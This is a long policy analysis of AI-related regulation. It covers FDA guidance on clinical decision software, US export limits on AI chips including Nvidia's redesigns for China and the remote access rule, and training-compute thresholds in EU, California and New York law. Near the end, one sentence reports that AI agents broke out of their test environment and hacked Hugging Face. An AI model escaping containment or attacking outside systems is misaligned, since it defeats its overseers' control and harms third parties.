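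FDA's recommendations partly guard against this. A maker should disclose the data, the validation results and the limits of the algorithm, not just have its model print reasons. Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies that the more their software is a "black box" to professionals, the greater the risk that FDA will call it a device. By that standard, a diagnostic assistant built on a general language model would have difficulty qualifying for the exemption if its maker could not describe the training data or point to clinical studies.

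But the fourth criterion tests what the maker intends to enable, not how doctors behave. A company can supply full documentation that nobody opens during a fifteen-minute appointment. FDA says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but does not make it a general condition. It also links automation bias mainly to urgency and the degree of automation, though a fluent explanation could mislead a doctor who has plenty of time. Testing whether doctors catch planted errors would measure independent review better than reading the label.

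The criticism is weaker when the software cites something the doctor can check. If an assistant suggests a drug interaction and links to the drug's approved labelling, the doctor can verify the claim even if the model's explanation of its reasoning is false. Predictions drawn from thousands of past patients are harder to check because there is no single document to consult.

### Changing coverage without a vote

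FDA's guidance does not bind the public, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the statute, but few companies want to test their reading of the statute against a regulator that can seek seizures and fines. Critics of the 2022 version thought FDA had used this influence to rewrite the law. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that Brad Thompson, a regulatory attorney, argued that the urgency condition went beyond the statute. The legal scholar Barbara Evans petitioned FDA, arguing that the guidance raised constitutional concerns by restricting the information doctors receive. FDA had not responded when Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* appeared.

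The 2026 revisions pleased many of these critics but gave outsiders less say. FDA had taken public comments on its 2019 draft. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA issued both January documents without seeking comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

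Guidance lets an agency correct mistakes quickly, and FDA fixed the leftover reference to urgency in 23 days. But the agency can reverse a change in coverage just as quickly.

The procedures for changing what FDA regulates are also uneven. To issue an order regulating an exempt function again, FDA must publish its evidence and take public comment. It avoided that procedure in 2022 by concluding that certain functions had never qualified for the exemption. In 2026 it stopped enforcing the requirements for some of the same functions, again without an order, and patients' groups had no formal chance to object beforehand.

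## US chip export controls: performance limits, consumer chips and end use

The US Commerce Department has mostly controlled AI chips with numerical limits, whereas FDA changed what it regulates by reinterpreting a few words in a statute. Since October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export rules, has used proxy thresholds to decide which chips a company needs a licence to sell to China. A manufacturer can check a design against a threshold before building it, but can also design a chip to fall just below it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, did this several times, and the bureau usually took a year or more to respond. In November 2026 the bureau added an end-use test, which depends on who uses the chips in a data centre.

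### The first limit and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the list of controlled goods. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It would review most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", so a licence requirement was close to a ban.

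A chip fell under 3A090 if it met two conditions. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. Second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, or be "programmable" to do so. The second condition mattered most for training, in which thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. It tested capability, so a seller could not comply by slowing the link in software if the buyer could undo the change.

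Nvidia's A100 reached 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 GB/s on the second. In November 2022, a month after the bureau issued the rule, Nvidia disclosed the A800, with the same processor speed but a 400 GB/s link. The company said the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. In March 2023 Nvidia disclosed the H800, a version of its newer H100 with a slower link than the H100's 900 GB/s.

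The slower link probably mattered less than the bureau had expected, because engineers can arrange training so that chips spend less time waiting for data from each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, then one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, on 2,048 H800s.

### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced two measures of the processor itself, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The new limits took effect on 17 November 2023, a year after the A800 became public.

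TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

Nvidia's data sheet advertises twice that speed, 3,958 trillion operations per second, but this assumes "sparse" data, which lets the chip skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. The rule uses the ordinary, "dense" figure. A later rule by the bureau, which gives the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP, supports this reading. The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100, and the advertised figure would put both at 31,664 TPP.

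Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. According to the National Law Review (2023), the bureau wanted to stop buyers from getting round the limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia split an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958 but the same density.

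Export Compliance Daily gives the full limits, which create a strict category, 3A090.a, and a lighter one, 3A090.b:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A company could sell a chip in the lighter category to China after notifying the bureau, if officials raised no objection within 25 days. Density doesn't matter below a TPP of 1,600. An H100 cut into ten pieces would therefore fall outside the limits, since each piece would have a TPP of 1,583, but connecting that many small chips is expensive and inefficient.

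### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Press reports described Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, in early November 2023, before the new limits were due to take effect. It can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Its 16-bit speed of 148 trillion gives the same result. Its processor is as large as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9. The H20's TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density put it outside the last row of the table. Nvidia sold it in China as an uncontrolled chip until April 2025, which fits these figures.

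The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is much worse for training, but it can be better at running a finished model. To write each word or part of a word for a single user, a chip has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. The H20 reads about 4,000 GB/s and the H100 about 3,350. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, so it became a poorer proxy for a chip's usefulness in AI as companies devoted more of their chips to running models.

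In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, but the H20 remained legal to export with the same kind of memory attached. The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, almost 17 months after the TPP limits took effect.

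The bureau set the new limits by letter and left the published TPP limits unchanged. According to press accounts of a notice Intel sent its Chinese customers, the new limits were 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of other data transfer, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. This returned link speed to the test 17 months after the bureau had removed it. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and supplies it had already ordered. In July the company said the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

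### January 2026: a limit drawn around existing chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went much further. Since 15 January 2026 officials have considered applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Applying the same calculation to the manufacturers' specifications shows how the limits fit the products:

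| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, so the bureau appears to have set the limit to fit chips it had already chosen. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which had needed a licence since the previous April. Exporters still need a licence for the H200, so the control covers as many chips as before. The bureau changed how it treats products that remain covered, as FDA did in its 2026 guidance.

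An applicant must also show, among other things, that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule
- exports will not delay orders from American customers
- total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States
- an independent US laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves
- the buyer will screen remote users

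The cap on shipments makes it pointless to design another chip only for China. Nvidia would have to sell two of a chip in the United States for every one it sent to China, so it could not ship a chip that had no American sales. The exporter must also explain on the application form any change to the chip's specifications since launch, which addresses capability drift.

The condition about existing products will work less well over time. A chip launched in 2027 with half the H200's performance would face the presumption of denial because it was not on sale in January 2026. As manufacturers retire the H200 and MI325X, fewer current products will qualify unless the bureau amends the rule.

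### Gaming chips

Graphics chips made for video games can also perform the calculations used in AI. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded a chip from 3A090 if it was "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and had a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, so the density limits do not apply to such a chip. The bureau said it did this to keep the broader limits from covering more and more chips made for other uses.

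Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, performs about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of roughly 5,285, which was too high for the exclusion. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that exporters could use the notification procedure for consumer chips of 4,800 TPP or more, but not for the same chips marketed for data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) describes the procedure as a requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips".

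In December 2023, Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D, a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China. It has 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the original. If speed falls in proportion to the number of cores, its TPP is about 4,707, just below the limit. When Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025, it offered a 5090D for China with a TPP of about 4,750.

Because of the exclusion, the way a manufacturer describes a chip can affect which limits apply. The RTX 4090D, a gaming card, has a density of about 7.7, which would put it in the strictest category if Nvidia marketed it for data centres. Nvidia also sold China a data centre card, the L20, based on the same processor design. To stay outside the limits, Nvidia had to reduce the L20's TPP to about 1,900, roughly two-fifths of the RTX 4090D's.

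Chinese buyers have had reasons to put gaming cards in servers. Trade publications reported in late 2023 that Chinese workshops were taking RTX 4090s apart and rebuilding them with coolers suited to server racks. Later reports described cards with their memory doubled to 48 gigabytes. In December 2023 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented PowerInfer, a program that let a single RTX 4090 run large language models only about 18% more slowly than an A100.

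This is good evidence that the cards can run AI models and that people wanted them for that purpose. It does not show that anyone has trained a leading model on them, which would be difficult. An ordinary RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast link to other cards. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each, it would take 28 cards just to hold the weights. The exclusion therefore seems better suited to preventing large-scale training than the use of finished models.

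A gaming card keeps its legal status even if the buyer installs it in a data centre, because its classification under 3A090 depends on the use the manufacturer designed and advertised it for. The FDA treated the behaviour of WHOOP's customers as evidence of its product's purpose, but 3A090 has no equivalent test based on buyers' behaviour. Separate controls on military users still apply. Nvidia also prohibits most data-centre use of its gaming software through its licence contract with customers.

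The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always accept a designer's description of a chip. Since January 2025, a factory that makes or packages certain advanced chips has had to presume that they fall under 3A090.a. This presumption can be overcome through an approved designer, an approved packaging company or a designer that meets set criteria (BIS, 2026). In November 2026, BIS reduced these options for designers in countries to which exports would need a licence.

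### Designing to a published number

The record supports the complaint that numeric limits encourage companies to design chips just below them. Yew and colleagues' term "avoision" fits some of these chips, but the redesigns differ greatly in how much performance they lost.

| Chip | Limit it was designed for | What Nvidia reduced | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s link | Link speed, by a third | The A100's TPP |
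| H800 | 600 GB/s link | Link speed, by more than half | The H100's TPP |
| H20 | 2,400 TPP | TPP, by 85% | Link speed and memory bandwidth |
| RTX 4090D | 4,800 TPP | TPP, by about 11% | Memory size |

If a limit measures the dangerous capability well, a chip just below it meets the regulator's aim. The 2023 rule was partly about chips "useful for training advanced AI", and Nvidia gave up much more of that usefulness with the H20 than with the A800. Lowering the 600 GB/s limit slightly would have left the same problem, because Nvidia could have slowed the link again without changing the processor.

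Companies also have a strong case for a numerical limit they know in advance. Developing an advanced chip takes years, and a manufacturer that learns the limit afterwards may have nowhere else to sell the product, as Nvidia's H20 losses showed. Several companies that commented on the 2022 rule asked for simpler controls, more consultation and more time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment before the controls began. The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to give short notice before a rule takes effect, but not to keep the limit secret.

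The letter about the H20 gave Nvidia no useful warning and came well over a year after the chip's specifications were public. The limits on sales volume in the January 2026 rule are better because manufacturers can calculate whether they qualify, and because the limits remove most of the profit from a chip tailored to the Chinese market. The bureau could keep those limits and replace the list of chips on sale in January 2026 with a test that new products can meet.

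### Chinese companies outside China

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is. Squire Patton Boggs explains that the bureau wanted to stop such companies from training models on servers they had set up abroad.

The bureau's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide licensing system for chips and moved the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies into it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, so exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

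A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) stated that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not cover the license requirement, because the requirement was older than the rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says that the administration "left the door open" during the intervening year, and that nobody knows how many chips companies exported in that time. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

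### The remote access rule

Renting chips remained legal throughout. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

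One commenter warned the bureau about this soon after the October 2022 rule. The bureau replied in October 2023 that it was "also concerned" and was still considering what to do. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The bureau's own rule took effect on 19 November 2026, more than three years after its reply. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

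The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of the chips involved. Exceeding it takes at least 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, 5,068 of the slower H20s or 334 of the faster B200s.

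These are large installations for most businesses but small ones for an AI developer. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed a buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to 2.7 times the new threshold. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At that rate, 757 H800s, roughly the threshold, could do the same work in about five months, so the limit slows a project of that size but doesn't prevent it.

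The rule also covers changes after the sale. For example, a Malaysian operator with 5,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to Chinese companies without a licence, because those 500 provide about 7.9 million TPP. If the Chinese customers rent another 300, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, even though nobody has shipped a chip. The operator would also need one if a Singaporean customer already using 800 of the chips became a subsidiary of a company in Beijing.

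This is a stronger trigger for re-review than Seattle's or San Diego's because it applies to equipment the control did not cover when the operator bought it. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. A US company could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need one under the remote access rule if the centre served Chinese customers above the threshold.

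### What remains in dispute

A company could try to stay below 12,000,000 TPP by spreading its work among several sites. The rule therefore adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This may be prudent compliance, but it also shows how operators might use the definition to split one large service into several smaller ones.

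Splitting chips across separate sites would hinder training more than other uses. Chips working on one training run have to exchange results often, and distance slows that exchange. An operator that only runs a finished model can put a complete copy at each site and send each customer to whichever site is free. Five sites with 700 H100s each might therefore handle as many queries as one site with 3,500, though whether they count as unlinked depends on how officials interpret balancing workloads.

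TPP also measures speed, and the threshold ignores how long the chips are used. A Chinese company can rent 700 H100s for a year, or 255,500 chip-days, and stay below the limit, but it would exceed the limit by renting 1,000 for a single day. Cloud companies already bill by the hour, so a limit on total use would be feasible, though easier to evade with several accounts. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding up capacity are important subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

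Whether earlier arrangements already needed a licence may be a costlier dispute. The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, which already required a licence for chips exported "for" companies with headquarters in China. An official could argue that chips bought to serve a Chinese tenant were always "for" that tenant. The operator could answer that it owned the chips and that the bureau had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley supports the operator, writing that the rules did not previously bar data centres from providing such access. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

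The May 2026 guidance helps operators somewhat by letting "bona fide" data centres continue using their chips until further notice. But it is based on the assumption that their activities are otherwise lawful, which is disputed. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion may now have to decide whether to report its past conduct as a possible violation.

### What an end-use test asks of enforcers

A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP and get the same result in any country, but it can't tell from the chip which company is using it or what for. To apply the remote access rule, an operator has to identify each customer's ultimate parent company, add up the capacity it provides to the relevant customers, and repeat the calculation when the parent or the capacity changes. Cloud companies know how many chips they rent out, but ownership is harder to trace because a customer may rent through a reseller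 or a newly formed company in a third country.

The bureau also has to prove that the supplier had "knowledge" of the prohibited use. This protects a supplier deceived by its customer, but it could reward one that asks few questions. The bureau tries to prevent this by requiring "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. If an operator abroad has no office or staff in the United States, the bureau's main sanction is still to cut off its supply of chips.

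The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos on social media, also requires checking how the chips are used. A company could run recommendations on 2,000 H100s during the day and train a language model on the same chips at night. To detect this, a cloud company would have to know what its customer's software was doing, and many cloud companies promise customers not to look. One answer would be to require exempt work to run on separate machines whose use is logged.

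The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how long enforcement can take even under the older rules. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports the following sequence, based on a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

1. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024.
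2. It asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025.
3. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US agents inspected it together with Singaporean police.
4. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. An end-use test requires officials to make many such decisions, each open to diplomatic pressure. A numeric limit removes some of that discretion, but politics can also change the number or how officials apply it, as the reversals over the H20 show.

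Remote access has one advantage for enforcement, because a data centre can end a customer's access in minutes, whereas US officials can seldom recover a chip smuggled into China. A late discovery is therefore less harmful, as long as the data centre's operator cooperates.

### The control on model weights

Export controls on chips aim to limit who can build advanced AI models, but someone who obtains a finished model's weights doesn't need to train it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, therefore added a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The category applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

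The bureau exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. It would have had no practical way to recall files that anyone could download, and many researchers and businesses depend on open models. But the exemption also meant that a developer needed permission to send a model's weights privately to a customer in some countries but not to publish them, so two models with identical capabilities could have different legal status.

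The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the most advanced open one, because protecting them would achieve little if foreign buyers could download something better. This exemption would have grown without amendment as open models improved, whereas the 4,800 limit for gaming chips stayed the same as the chips became faster. To apply the exemption, officials would have needed a way to compare how powerful models were, which is harder than checking download pages or training records.

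In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned how well 4E091 would have worked. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed 4E091, 22 months after the bureau created it.

The government still restricted particular models in the meantime. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced AI models. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the restrictions at the start of July, after the company had strengthened its safeguards. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, far less time than any correction to the chip limits took, but other developers had no published threshold for judging whether their own models might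 be restricted next.

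## Training compute thresholds in EU and US law

The European Union, California and New York have published thresholds for training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, which a developer can check before training begins. Most chip export limits instead measure operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a week, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running continuously at full speed.

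As companies buy more chips, more models pass a fixed compute threshold, including many that are far less capable than the best. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute, so a capable model can stay below the threshold.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from its list of high-risk uses. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, explains that lawmakers first built the Act around a technologically neutral definition of AI systems, then added rules for models when products like ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. It considers the compute thresholds in those rules a significant departure from technological neutrality.

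The strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk". Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. For the provider, the procedure is as follows:

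1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it.
2. The provider may argue in the notification that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category.
3. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

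The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. In its published answers on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation, though it calls these views preliminary. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

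The EU AI Act combines a capability test with a compute threshold that serves as a proxy for capability, and the two age differently. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, but the threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it. A model just over the threshold in 2023 was probably among the most advanced, but the presumption of high-impact capabilities is much harder to justify for a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2026.

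The rules for models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to a timeline by the privacy think tank FPF (2026).

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, with a simple formula:

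training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 63% of the EU's threshold, so the Act's presumption of systemic risk does not apply. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold.

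When a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, well above it. Despite V3's strength, the Commission would have needed to use the criteria in Annex XIII to put it in the strictest category.

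The unit of measurement could also become outdated. Heim and Koessler note that most training now uses floating-point operations but that this could change, and they prefer the broader term "operations". California's law counts "integer or floating-point" operations. The EU's text mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained a model with integer arithmetic could argue that it had used none.

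### Who answers for a modified model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. As a rough test, it becomes the provider if its further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

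For example, if a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. That is twice the systemic-risk threshold for a new model. The guidelines spare small firms that adapt a chatbot to their own documents, but they measure a modification by the compute it uses rather than by its effect. Recent reasoning models show that a modification can have a large effect even when it uses little compute.

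The original developer faces a stricter rule because its training compute is counted cumulatively. If it trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 6 × 10^23 to improve it, the total passes 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. A software update can therefore trigger a new review if it involves enough training.

### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first US threshold in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what they found when testing it for dangerous behaviour. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions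 regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department replaced the initial thresholds.

California adopted the same figure on its second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047.

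Under SB 53, a developer that meets the compute threshold must publish a safety framework and detailed reports on its models if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, developers that meet only the compute threshold publish a higher-level summary. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's largest models under the lighter rules.

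According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill was amended to satisfy opponents. The amendments raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, removed models below the compute threshold, and struck out the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. That power was the quickest way to keep the law current. Instead, from 2027 the state's Department of Technology will advise legislators on redefining the law's scope, and an outdated number will stay in force until they pass another bill.

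New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Legislators and the governor then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's and replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

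| Law | Compute threshold | Condition about the company | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | The Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Full duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature |

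A good compute threshold does not guarantee that a law will cover the events people care about. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That threshold depends mainly on whether an incident caused death or injury or showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so lowering the law's compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable.

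### More models over the threshold

In 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25, or five times the threshold. By December 2026, leading models used roughly 10^27, about a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed a 10^25 cutoff proposed in the debate over federal safety legislation. He argued that it would burden smaller developers with costs that large laboratories can easily absorb.

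Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

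| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The American threshold has the same problem as the EU's. It started ten times higher, so models take longer to reach it, but under the median forecast it will cover more models at the end of 2028 than the EU threshold did in 2025.

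These forecasts count models worldwide, and the number a regulator has to supervise could be quite different. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never be on sale in the EU and that the Act might not treat image generators as general-purpose. But companies that modify models could add to the total. The forecasts also depend on the share of all compute that goes into the largest training run, which has varied widely from year to year.

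Counts from 2026 are too vague to test the forecast. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) repeats a second-hand report that more than 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in May. Going from 30 models in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 requires growth of about 60% a year, which would mean about 50 models by May 2026. "More than 30" is consistent with both that rate and almost no growth. According to the article's headline, the number has more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier count of about 30 unless the two counts used different criteria.

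A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. Based on the figures above, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 in 2023 and about 10^26 in late 2026.

One disadvantage is that a developer could not be sure of its legal position when planning a model, because a rival might finish a much larger one first. Somebody would also have to establish the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A model as capable as the best of 2023 would fall outside the rules once the largest runs had grown enough, even if it could still do the same harm.

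### The same abilities for less compute

Better training methods have the opposite effect on a fixed threshold. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the law passed would take 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, three years later. A developer could then build a model with that ability using less than 4% of the compute that triggers the presumption.

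At the same rate, the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would, after five months, produce a model as capable as 10^25 FLOP could at the start.

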